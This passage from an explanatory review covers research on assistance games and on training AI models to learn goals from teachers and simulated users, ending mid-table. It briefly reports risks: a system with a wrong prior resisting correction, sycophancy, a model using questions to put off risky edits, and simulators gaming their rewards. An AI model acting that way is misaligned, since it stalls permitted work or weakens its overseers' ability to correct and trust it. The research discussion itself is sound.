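Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built one house five times, the first time for practice. The other four times, they worked alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, they gave the expert an average of 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitation-trained assistant 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

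Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one example, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke a single block, it removed the other surplus blocks. Nobody had programmed this response. A person is unlikely to break a block that belongs in the plan, and houses usually have level walls, so one broken block is evidence that the whole top row should be removed. In the kitchen example, the equivalent would be moving the glasses down after a correction about a mug.

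But the assistant revises only its beliefs about the blueprint. Someone might want low walls to see over them, and the assistant would learn the height without learning the reason. If a hedge later grew up outside, the assistant could not work out that the low walls no longer served their purpose. Inferring a new end state for each person is far more flexible than storing one, but the designers limited θ to describing end states.

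The comparison with imitation is also less decisive than the ratings make it look. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of them. They didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage for language models, because people can't easily judge a single action such as a step to the left. The participants also had a complete plan in front of them, whereas people who ask for help often don't know exactly what they want.

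### Eight ways to simulate a person

An assistant trained with a simulated person may learn habits that don't suit real people. To find the best simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with a human helper, and compared eight models of human behaviour. Two used PPO or AlphaZero to maximise the reward. Three imitated the recordings, using the solo sessions, the assisted sessions, or both. The other three used piKL, which combines imitation with tree search to look for rewarding actions while favouring those a person would be likely to take.

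| Human model | Error in predicting real actions (lower is better) | House built after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation (three versions) | 1.89–2.13 | 8–10% | 58–71% |
| Imitation with search (three versions) | 1.98–2.25 | 25–26% | 82–92% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The reward-seeking models built far faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The imitators predicted well, but their small errors accumulated and they fell behind. Adding search to the imitators brought their speed close to that of people, partly because the researchers had tuned a search setting for that purpose. The researchers also trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with models that combined imitation and search did best overall,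 and those trained with the reward-seeking models did worst.

This matters beyond Minecraft because the PPO model approximates noisy rationality, the usual model of human behavior. Noisy rationality may work for a choice between two shelves but poorly describe someone carrying out hundreds of steps. Chan and colleagues' slot-machine experiments had already shown that an assistant with the wrong human model can leave people worse off than no assistant. In the Minecraft work, 18 recordings of five people were enough to produce an assistant that helped the 16 participants in the later study, although everyone was doing the same kind of task.

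### When the prior is wrong

The designer also has to supply the prior over goals. In Minecraft, it came from a collection of houses that people had built. The test houses came from the same collection, so the tests don't show what the assistant would do for someone who wanted a bridge. Under Bayes' rule, a goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the assistant observes. Russell's report acknowledges the related danger that a system with the wrong prior may come to believe it knows people's preferences perfectly and then resist correction.

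In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when an assistant considers the wrong goals or too many. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. When four blocks surrounded the person and the assistant considered two possible goals, including the right one, the person always got there. Success fell to 55% when the right goal was missing from the two, and to 50% when the assistant considered every square a possible goal. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the square the person was heading for. The person then stood next to it and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither moved again.

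Trouble can arise even if the right goal is in the prior with a substantial probability. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with building blocks. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each, with the person going first. The person wants one of two shapes. The *wide* shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the *tall* shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person builds as if alone would expect this move with probability 1 for the wide shape. For the tall shape it would expect it with probability ½, because either block could go first. If *b* is its initial belief in the wide shape, its new belief is

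*b* / (*b* + ½ · (1 − *b*)) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*)

With *b* = 0.25 this is 0.4. The robot still favours the tall shape and wrongly puts its block on top. Starting with a block on top would also have been wrong, so the person has no way to get the wide shape. The same happens whenever *b* is below one third, however rational the robot assumes the person to be.

### Reading an action as a message

The remedy that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose is for the robot to interpret the person's move as a deliberate signal. The robot reasons in four steps:

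1. It imagines a person who builds as if alone.
2. It imagines a simple robot that interprets moves on that assumption and sometimes slips, mostly when it is unsure.
3. It imagines a person who anticipates this simple robot. If she wants the tall shape, she puts her block on top first, because that leaves the simple robot in no doubt. If she wants the wide shape, she puts it at the side.
4. It interprets the real person's move as if she were the person in step 3.

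A block at the side now means the wide shape. As the robot's model of the person approaches perfect rationality, its belief in that shape approaches 1 from any starting belief above zero. The person loses nothing by signaling this way, because putting the top block first works just as well for building the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot *corrigible*, meaning that the person can always steer it to the shape she wants, whatever it believed beforehand.

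They prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible strategy for both players if every goal has its own signal and no signal makes the person worse off. Their algorithm checks both conditions before relying on the method, which takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has. The check is fast for two shapes but impossible for the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses in the Minecraft game, because no program could list them all. The game also has only about 20,000 actions, so a single action couldn't identify one house. They leave the case where an action fits several goals to future work.

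The method also does worse when people don't signal. Suppose the prior is correct, so that a quarter of users want the wide shape, and all users build as if alone. The simple robot satisfies only the 75% who want the tall shape. The signal-reading robot satisfies everyone who wants the wide shape but only half of the others, those who happen to start with the top block, for a total of 62.5%. But once its users learn the convention, they can get the right shape every time, which the simple robot's users can't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make a similar point in reply to earlier doubts about robots that expect to be taught. They argue that such a robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is wrong. They support the method with calculations on the block example, and it would take an experiment with real users to find out whether people would learn the convention.

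### Helping without inferring a goal

If the prior and the human model are both likely to be wrong, an assistant could avoid guessing the goal. Du and colleagues trained theirs to increase the person's *empowerment*, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what happens next. In a simple grid, it is roughly the logarithm of the number of different situations the person could bring about. A kitchen robot trained this way might clear the worktop and move a stool out of the way so that the woman could put the mugs wherever she liked.

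On the grid, the surrounded person now reached the goal every time. Successful trips took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the assistant inferred the goal from two candidates that included the right one. Inference is the better choice when the designer can list a few goals and be sure they include the right one. Du and colleagues also tested a simplified measure of empowerment on people steering a simulated moon lander that is very hard to control. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed it more often.

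Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, extended the idea to more complex settings. Their method, ESR, trains one network to predict future situations from the person's current action and another to predict them without knowing that action. The assistant earns more reward when knowing the action improves the prediction, because that means the action affects what happens. They tested assistants with a simulated cook in three kitchens from Overcooked, a cooking game for two. In the most cramped kitchen, ESR scored 91.3, an assistant that acted at random scored 69.3, one that inferred the cook's reward scored 39.2, and the earlier empowerment method scored 5.1. ESR also came first in the other two kitchens. But the reward-inferring assistant was never clearly better than random, so these results are weak evidence of how ESR would compare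 with a good one. The experiments didn't include real people.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and what people want. For a noisily rational person, and for plans that look far enough ahead,

√(empowerment) ≤ (β/*e*) · (average reward)

where β is the person's rationality parameter and *e* is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of reward. However, the average covers all the goals the person might have, and the proof assumes that these are spread evenly over every possible situation. In the kitchen, that would make the woman as likely to want her mugs in pieces on the floor as on a shelf. The theorem promises nothing about the goal she actually has.

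Some goals also require people to give up options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that has fewer choices of holiday after deciding to have a child. An assistant that only maximised empowerment might discourage that decision. The researchers add that designers must decide whom to empower, and that reversing a sign in the method would produce an assistant that takes control away from someone. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, a list of recent work, includes a paper by several of the same researchers on training language-model agents to empower people.

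### From blocks to conversation

Lawrence Chan, the first author of the slot-machine study, has become sceptical of assistance games. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan argues that they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and that the theory wasn't very fruitful. By 2022, the field had settled on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is cruder. Chan also points to the odd assumption that people know their own reward function. Without that assumption, the assistant has to track both a person's preferences and their beliefs about those preferences, which makes the hidden part of the problem much larger.

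In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who play many rounds, with a preference that may change each time. With only ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of strategies. They give the first efficient algorithms that guarantee the two players, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that a huge class of apparently intractable problems had fast randomised solutions.

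This limit applies to the worst case, and particular games can be much easier. The guarantee is hard to use with real people because the person would also have to follow one of the algorithms, and the assistant would have to see the reward after every round. A kitchen robot can't see how much the woman benefits from each mug it puts away.

AssistanceZero answers part of Chan's objection, since it works in a game with far more possible goals than earlier methods had handled. Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how to apply the approach to language models. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. One language model would play the user, who knows the description, and another, also given the description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would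 have a reason to ask about unclear requests. It would also gain less from deception, because fooling the simulated user wouldn't fool the judge. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. Some tests would be hidden from the user, so the assistant would benefit from finding bugs the user hadn't noticed.

The sketch depends on complete descriptions. If a description included "put the mugs on the lower left shelf" but left out the woman's shoulder, the judge would reward an assistant for filling that shelf even after the carpenter had moved it above her head.

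## Training the ability to learn from a teacher

AssistanceZero could infer a builder's plan from a few blocks because it had trained with simulated builders in thousands of games. The skill of inferring plans was useful to it afterwards, though the plans from those games were not. Other researchers train this skill with teachers who give demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or hints.

### Two loops

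This kind of training is meta-learning, and it has two loops. In the inner loop, the system learns one task from one teacher. In the outer loop, a training algorithm adjusts the system's weights so that the inner loop works better across many tasks. The outer loop tries to maximise

J(*w*) = E[ R(*w*, *H*; τ) ]

where *w* stands for the starting weights, τ is a task drawn at random, *H* is what the teacher has done so far in that task, and R is the reward for the system's performance on it. *H* grows during the inner loop, and *w* changes only in the outer loop.

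The inner loop stores information about the current task, usually in temporary memory such as a context window, and loses it when the task ends. The outer loop stores whatever helped across many tasks, such as which goals are common, how teachers express them and how broadly a correction tends to apply.

Suppose a company trains the revising robot in 10,000 simulated kitchens. Each owner has a private reason for where things go, and the robot receives a few corrections before the program scores how it puts away the rest of the dishes. When the robot reaches the woman's house, its weights contain no information about her shoulder. But it applies "I can't lift my arm that far" to plates as well as mugs, because in training it lost points whenever it moved only the mugs. Whether the inner loop learns goals depends on what the outer loop rewards. If the program had scored only the object the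 owner had just mentioned, the same training could have produced a robot that quickly swaps one stored outcome for another.

### A teacher who pays to move

Woodward and colleagues' fruit-collecting assistant is an early example of the two loops. In their basic experiments, two agents moved around a grid of 25 squares with ten objects of two kinds. Both agents received +1 for each object of the right kind that either of them collected and −1 for each of the wrong kind. One agent, which Woodward and colleagues call the principal, knew which kind was right.

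In one version, the pair lost 0.4 points for each step the principal took, so teaching the assistant by moving lowered their score. The pair averaged 3.6 points per game, 3.2 of them earned by the assistant, compared with 1.2 for a principal working alone and 4.0 when the assistant also knew the right kind from the start. The assistant could even learn from a principal who stayed still. When it had no memory of earlier moves, the pair scored only 2.0.

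The assistant learned in different ways in other versions of the game. When it could see only the neighbouring squares, it followed the principal until a move revealed the answer, then left to collect objects. In another version, the assistant already knew the answer in half the games, so the principal had less reason to volunteer it. The two developed a form of question and answer that nobody had programmed. An assistant that didn't know the answer moved to where the principal could see it, and the principal took a step closer only if the object was worth collecting.

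Ten people then played as the principal, in a version where the agents saw images of the grid. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone. The average was 4.6 when the assistant played with the simulated principal from its training. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. When Woodward and colleagues left those games out, the average with people rose to 4.7, so the assistant coordinated well with people when it understood them.

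The misunderstandings show how the outer loop can store one teacher's habits. In the version with limited vision, both agents tended to make the same first move in every game, but the direction of that move differed between training runs. A newcomer wouldn't know the convention. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many different partners. They also warn that the assistant can learn only from the kinds of behaviour that emerged in training.

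### Starting close to many goals

The inner loop can also change weights, as long as it changes a copy for each task. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used this to reduce the number of comparisons that a robot needs from a person. They trained a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, using a method called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). For each task *i*, the inner loop takes a step that reduces the model's errors on that task's comparisons *Dᵢ*:

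*wᵢ* = *w* − α · ∇L(*w*, *Dᵢ*)

L measures how badly the model predicts the comparisons, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop searches for the starting weights *w* that minimize the total error after the step, Σ L(*wᵢ*, *Dᵢ*). The starting weights need only be a short step away from predicting each task's comparisons well.

Hejna and Sadigh trained the reward model on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm and tested it on six new ones. The arm learned almost all of the new tasks, with success rates near 100%, from a twentieth of the comparisons that an earlier method, PEBBLE, had used. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few. A program with access to the true reward made these comparisons, but the method also worked when people made them. A physical robot using the method pushed a block to within an average of 19 cm of one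 target and 6 cm of another, compared with 28 cm and 17 cm using PEBBLE.

Compared with the fruit game, this inner loop stores something closer to a general goal, because a reward function can rank results that the person never compared. But training on past tasks can also hurt performance on a new one. In a task where a robot arm can close a door by slamming into it, PEBBLE made some progress with human feedback, but Hejna and Sadigh think earlier tasks had biased their own method towards grasping the handle first. They expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better on a task very different from the training tasks.

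People also had trouble answering the questions. The method picked pairs of clips that several versions of the reward model disagreed on, and the two clips often looked identical to a person. The researchers added a button for skipping a question and mixed in more randomly chosen pairs.

### Predicting the lesson or only its result

Language models let the inner loop run as an ordinary conversation. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) had 35 people without technical expertise teach five types of robot a total of 78 tasks by chat, mostly in simulation. The language model answered each message with a few lines of code that defined a reward, such as one for bringing the gripper close to an apple. A motion planner then found movements that scored well, and the person watched the result and commented on it.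 After at most seven rounds of feedback, the person recorded whether the robot had succeeded.

The conversation was the inner loop. For the outer loop, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 299 successful conversations, plus reworded versions of them, to produce two models. LMPC-Skip learned to predict the final, correct code directly from the conversation so far. LMPC-Rollouts learned to predict the whole rest of the conversation, including what the person would say. After each message from the person, LMPC-Rollouts generates eight possible continuations, picks the one that reaches success in the fewest turns, and gives the first reply from that continuation.

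The table shows results on tasks not in the training data. The retrieval model wasn't fine-tuned but received similar past examples in its context. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Model | Succeeded at first reply | Succeeded after feedback | Total success | Success rate once the first reply had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5% | 21.9% | 39.4% | 27% |
| Retrieval | 27.9% | 24.0% | 51.9% | 33% |
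| LMPC-Skip | 41.7% | 17.8% | 59.4% | 31% |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 34.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% | 48% |

LMPC-Skip raised total success by 20 points, but almost all of the gain came from better first replies. When its first reply failed, it was only slightly more likely to recover than the original model, while LMPC-Rollouts recovered almost half the time. Better first replies probably leave harder sessions to recover from, so this comparison may understate how much both models improved. A rise in overall success is therefore weak evidence that a system has become easier to teach. The rate of success after a correction is more informative.

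LMPC-Rollouts also reduced the average number of turns in successful sessions from 2.4 to 1.9, and raised success by 31.5 percentage points on two types of robot that were missing from its training data. Part of the benefit came from modelling good teachers. The researchers labelled the sessions of the ten most effective people "top-user", then applied that label to everyone who used the finished model. In tests on two types of robot, success on new tasks was 10.5 points lower without the labels, and 21.7 points lower when the model trained only on the best teachers' sessions. The model seems to have needed both the full range of conversations and a label marking which ones to follow.

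### Social meta-learning

Children are thought to learn how to learn from other people, a process that psychologists call social meta-learning. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, turned this into a training method at Google DeepMind. A *student* model tries to solve a problem in conversation with a *teacher* model that has private information about it. Both can start as copies of the same model, because the teacher's advantage lies in what it has been told. Training follows these steps:

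1. A program gives the student a complete maths or coding problem. The teacher can also see the correct answer or, for code, the results of running the student's program on test cases.
2. The student replies with an attempt or a question.
3. If the attempt is correct, the conversation ends with a reward of 1. Otherwise the teacher responds with guidance, and the student replies again.
4. If the student hasn't solved the problem after four turns, the reward is 0.
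5. The program runs eight conversations about the same problem and compares their rewards.

The reward applies to the whole conversation. To decide which conversations to reinforce, the training algorithm calculates how far each reward *r* is from the average for the group:

A = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight conversations succeed. Leaving aside a discount that Cook and colleagues apply to later turns, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The student becomes more likely to produce everything it wrote in the two successful conversations, which can include a wrong first attempt that led the teacher to give a useful hint.

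The student is a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, trained on 2,000 competition maths problems. On 500 new problems, it kept improving for ten turns, although it had trained on conversations of at most four turns. The researchers also trained a comparison model with the same reinforcement learning algorithm but no teacher, and gave it four times as many attempts per problem to make up for the shorter exchanges. The comparison model did about as well on the first turn but fell further behind as the conversation went on, so the difference came from how the two models used the teacher's comments.

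Cook and colleagues also measured the inner loop directly by tracking the probability the model assigned to the correct answer after each comment from the teacher. This probability rose as the conversation progressed for a student trained to imitate successful conversations, but showed no clear trend for the original model.

The skill also carried over between subjects. Students trained on maths made better use of test results when writing code, and students trained on code made better use of hints in maths. A stronger teacher helped at test time because its hints were more informative, but using one in training made little difference. Students can apparently learn to use feedback from a teacher no more capable than themselves, if the teacher has the answer.

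Training on conversations didn't make the student ask many questions, so Cook and colleagues added an earlier stage called *Q-priming*. They generated practice conversations and replaced some of the student's wrong attempts with questions. They replaced a wrong attempt at turn *t* with probability 0.75 to the power *t*, which is 75% for the first attempt and 32% for the fourth. The student learned to imitate these conversations before reinforcement learning began. It kept asking questions afterwards and solved more problems than a student whose practice conversations had no added questions.

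To write useful questions for Q-priming, the model was given its failed attempt and the teacher's private information. In use, it has to choose a question without knowing the answer. Q-priming can teach it to ask more often and in a helpful form, but recognising what information is missing is a separate skill that it has to learn in the reinforcement learning stage.

### Problems that arrive in pieces

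People often leave out details when they ask for something and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) presents the Lost-in-Conversation benchmark, which tests how well models cope with this. The benchmark splits a complete instruction into pieces called *shards*. In one example, the first shard asks how long it will take a boy named Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later shards add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A small language model plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation best. The conversation ends when the assistant gives the right answer or the shards run out.

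Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so an assistant that answers before it hears about the melting will say three hours. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their earlier answers. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instruction arrived piece by piece instead of in full at the start. To separate the effect of receiving information gradually from the effect of rewording it, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces at once as a list.

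Newer models have improved, though unevenly. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average drop had shrunk to 33% when Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward in early 2026, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering. Most still did worse when a question arrived in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy.

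Cook and colleagues used the benchmark to test whether social meta-learning helps with incomplete problems. Their students had trained only on complete ones. The table shows the percentage of the benchmark's maths problems that each version of the model solved.

| Training | Whole problem at once | Problem in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Imitating correct solutions | 92.5 | 63.3 |
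| Reinforcement learning, single turn | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| Social meta-learning with reinforcement learning | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Single-turn training improved results on problems given whole, but hardly at all on problems given in pieces. Social meta-learning added 7.2 points on problems given in pieces, even though the teacher in training had corrected mistakes and the user in the benchmark only supplied facts. This is good evidence that the student learned a skill that extends beyond the training conversations. However, the gap between the two kinds of problem only shrank from 29.3 to 24.2 points, so most of it remained. With Q-priming, the student also made far fewer premature attempts and was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question.

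### Using a hint and understanding a wish

These results show that a system can learn how to learn from a teacher, but it is less clear that it has learned how to learn a goal. In Cook and colleagues' conversations, the goal was always a correct answer, and the student was rewarded only for that. The teacher privately knew the solution, whereas in an assistance game the teacher privately knows the criterion for judging solutions. A student could therefore become excellent at using hints without having to work out what someone wants.

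The fruit game is much simpler, but it is a better test in this respect because the goal changed from game to game. The assistant had only two goals to choose between, though, and it had trained on both.

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to train a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on maths problems. With a teacher's help, the trained model nearly matched the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult applied maths. In one conversation, the original model repeated the same wrong answer after two detailed corrections, while the trained one revised its approach each time and eventually solved the problem. The researchers call this tendency to change an answer *in-context plasticity*. Their detectors flagged the teacher for giving away answers in only 0.3% of cases on average.

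They then tested the trained model on ten other kinds of multi-turn task, without a teacher. Its score rose from 75.0 to 87.5 in maze navigation, and from 53.0 to 72.0 in a puzzle about grouping words. The gains were smaller on the two tasks most about people's tastes. Its score rose from 29.3 to 32.5 in eliciting a user's preferences, and from 69.3 to 69.6 in film recommendation. Practice on tasks with correct answers seems to transfer only weakly to learning what a person likes.

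A further experiment suggests why. The researchers trained a model to predict the teacher's criticism as well as respond to it. The model could then criticise and correct its own attempts without seeing the answer, and it outperformed a student whose teacher had the answer. This is an impressive way to improve at maths, where a capable model can find its own mistakes. But a robot can't discover by self-criticism that the woman has a bad shoulder, because that information exists only outside the robot.

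Some of the gains on incomplete problems may have an even simpler explanation, which is that the models learned to wait for the facts and put them together. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to hold back until they had enough information, then answer as they would have if given the whole problem at once. The only guide to a good answer was the models' own answers to complete problems. The paper concludes that this largely closes the gap between problems given in pieces and problems given whole. A model can therefore do well on Lost-in-Conversation by waiting and combining the facts, because each new shard fills in the original problem without changing the user's goal.

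Training with a reliable teacher could also encourage sycophancy, a possibility that Klissarov and colleagues raise and leave for future work. The teachers in these experiments knew the answer, so the outer loop rewarded students for following their hints. A real person may be mistaken, or may ask for something that defeats their own purpose. One way to test whether the training encourages sycophancy would be to include teachers who are sometimes wrong, and reward the student for results the teacher would endorse after learning the facts.

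Cook and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments assume a fixed goal and an answer that a program can check. They name tutoring and recommendation as cases where what the user wants or knows may change during the conversation. If the woman's shoulder healed halfway through a session, a robot that had only learned to accumulate hints would combine her old remarks with her new ones. To follow her new wishes, it would have to recognise that "put them by the kettle now" replaces part of what she said before.

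### Simulated users with minds of their own

To train with subjective goals, researchers need teachers who have tastes. Real people are too slow and expensive for the thousands of conversations that reinforcement learning requires, so most projects use a language model to play the user. Because these models were trained to be helpful, they tend to play users who state their needs clearly and cooperate with whatever the assistant does.

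*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters to real users. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. Each simulated user had a purpose, such as making a text more concise, which a language model had extracted from a real conversation. The assistant never saw this purpose, but two judge models did, and they scored each conversation from 0 to 10. This training is closer to learning a goal than the maths conversations were, because what counts as a good reply depends on the user's purpose.

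Then 283 people compared the assistants. The assistant trained with a role-playing language model won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained version, which is no better than chance. It had learned to score well with its simulated partner, but none of that carried over to people. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained version and 57.3% against the assistant trained by role-play.

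On a separate test based on real conversations, the learned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and there was no significant difference in maths and coding. A realistic teacher therefore matters most in tasks with no correct answer to check, which is also where learning the user's goal matters most. Using a larger language model for the role-playing simulator made little difference, but a larger learned simulator produced a better assistant.

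The results are limited as evidence of goal learning in two ways. Each purpose stayed the same throughout a conversation. Participants also judged the assistants by preference, so they could have favored one for its pleasing manner as well as for its better understanding.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that can play more difficult users. They first measured how much cooperative simulators overstate an agent's performance. An AI agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of a set of customer-service tasks with real users, but between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading language models played the users. An agent trained or tested only with such simulated users would face an easier job than the real one.

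MIMESIS learned from human conversations, including some in which people had reported why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. Before each message, it writes a private thought that the agent can't see. Reinforcement learning then taught it 13 kinds of awkward behaviour found in real conversations, such as judging the agent by unstated criteria, gradually changing its requirements, and refusing to answer a clarifying question. Training rewarded it for showing these behaviours naturally and at plausible moments, and penalised it for merely describing them.

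The researchers then trained agents in several interactive environments and tested them in eight, three of them new, with nine simulated users that were not used in training. Agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user scored 26.1 on average, those trained with MIMESIS scored 29.5, and a third group that also learned from coaching notes scored 31.1. After each conversation, another model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, and wrote a note on how the agent's reply could have been better. Training then used the note much as self-distillation uses a user's reply.

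The private thoughts make this a promising way to teach an agent about reasons. An ordinary chat log might show that a user rejected a long answer, while a private thought could show that the user had only a minute to read it. But a model writes the thoughts, so they are only as accurate as its understanding of people. Phan and colleagues tested the trained agents with other simulators, not real users. They also averaged conversations in which the goal shifted together with those in which it stayed the same, so an agent could have improved by becoming more patient with difficult users, without becoming better at following a changing goal.

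Simulators can also learn shortcuts during their own training. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes rewarding a simulator both for conveying its whole task and for sounding like a person. It warns that a simulator can easily maximise one reward at the expense of the other, for example by putting every requirement into its first message. An assistant trained with that simulator would get no practice at inferring requirements, because it would be given them all at the start.

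## Deciding when to ask and when to act

Training can make a model ask more questions, as Q-priming did, but asking more isn't always better. Cursor found that its model used questions to put off risky edits. People also hand over tasks partly so they can stop thinking about them, so an assistant that is unsure what someone wants needs a way to tell whether a question is worth the interruption.

Decision theorists worked out a rule for this in the 1960s. The *value of information* of a question is the reward the assistant can expect if it acts after hearing the answer, minus the reward it can expect if it acts now. Asking pays only if this gain is larger than the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule to language-model agents in this form:

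V(*b*) = maxₐ Σ *b*(θ) · U(θ, *a*)

net value of *q* = Σ P(*y* | *q*) · V(*b′*) − V(*b*) − *c*

Here *b*(θ) is the probability the assistant gives to goal θ, and U(θ, *a*) is how well action *a* serves that goal, so V(*b*) is the expected reward of the best action under the current belief. The second sum runs over the possible answers *y* to question *q*. *b′* is the belief after hearing an answer, and *c* is the burden the question places on the person.

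### A hook for a mug

Suppose the woman asks her robot to put up a hook for her favourite mug while she is out. The robot thinks there is a 0.7 probability that she wants it on the wall by the kettle and a 0.3 probability that she wants it on the wall by the sink. A hook in the right place is worth 1 and a hook in the wrong place is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, it picks the wall by the kettle, for an expected value of 0.7. If it phones her first, it will get the place right, so her answer is worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Interrupting her subtracts 0.1, which leaves asking with a value of 0.9. This is more than 0.7, so the robot should ask.

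Now suppose she is at home and the hook is a stick-on one. If the robot puts it in the wrong place, she can tell the robot to move it, which takes 0.15 off the value of the result. Acting first is now worth 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · (1 − 0.15) = 0.955, which is more than asking is worth. If the robot asks first, she has to answer a question every time, but if it acts first, she has to correct it only three times in ten. At these odds, asking first makes sense only if a correction is more than three times as much trouble as a question.

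If the robot has to drill into the tiles, a mistake does lasting damage. If a hole in the wrong place scores −2, acting at once has an expected score of 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · (−2) = 0.1, while asking still has an expected score of 0.9.

The robot's confidence is the same in all three cases. Many agents ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but no threshold gives the right decision in all three. Dong and colleagues tested this with tasks that had different stakes, such as guessing an animal for 1 point and diagnosing an illness for 10. Their method, which needed no tuning, matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking.

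### How REVOIR compares a question with an attempt

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, extend the calculation to corrections. Their method, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game and needs no training. When a user asks it an ambiguous question, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model writes five guesses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
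2. The model drafts an answer and rates it against every guess. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. If the user will be able to reply, the model also writes the correction that a user with each intent would give, and rates the answer it would produce next. The program multiplies the result by the chance of a correction and adds it to the value of acting.
4. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each one, it writes the replies that users with the different intents would give, revises its guesses after each reply, and rates the answer it would then produce. The program averages the ratings and subtracts the cost of reading the question and replying.
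5. If the best question is worth more than acting, REVOIR asks it and starts again with the user's real reply. Otherwise it gives its answer.

The program estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight. In the hook example, this gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is exactly right, but the estimate is rougher when an answer covers several meanings. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it undervalues questions that are useful mainly for leading to better ones.

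Allowing corrections changed REVOIR's behaviour roughly as the hook example suggests. With a small language model and a large word budget, it asked an average of 5.2 questions when its first answer was final. When the simulated user could correct it, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. A system that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold went from 3.9 questions to 9.9 when corrections were allowed, and also received 2.0 corrections. On the smallest word budget, however, REVOIR's total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

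The second test was ADAPT, a simulated household in which an agent prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The table shows the percentage of preferences each method satisfied. "Familiar" users are those whose preferences were available for fine-tuning or as examples in the prompt.

| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
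|---|---|---|---|
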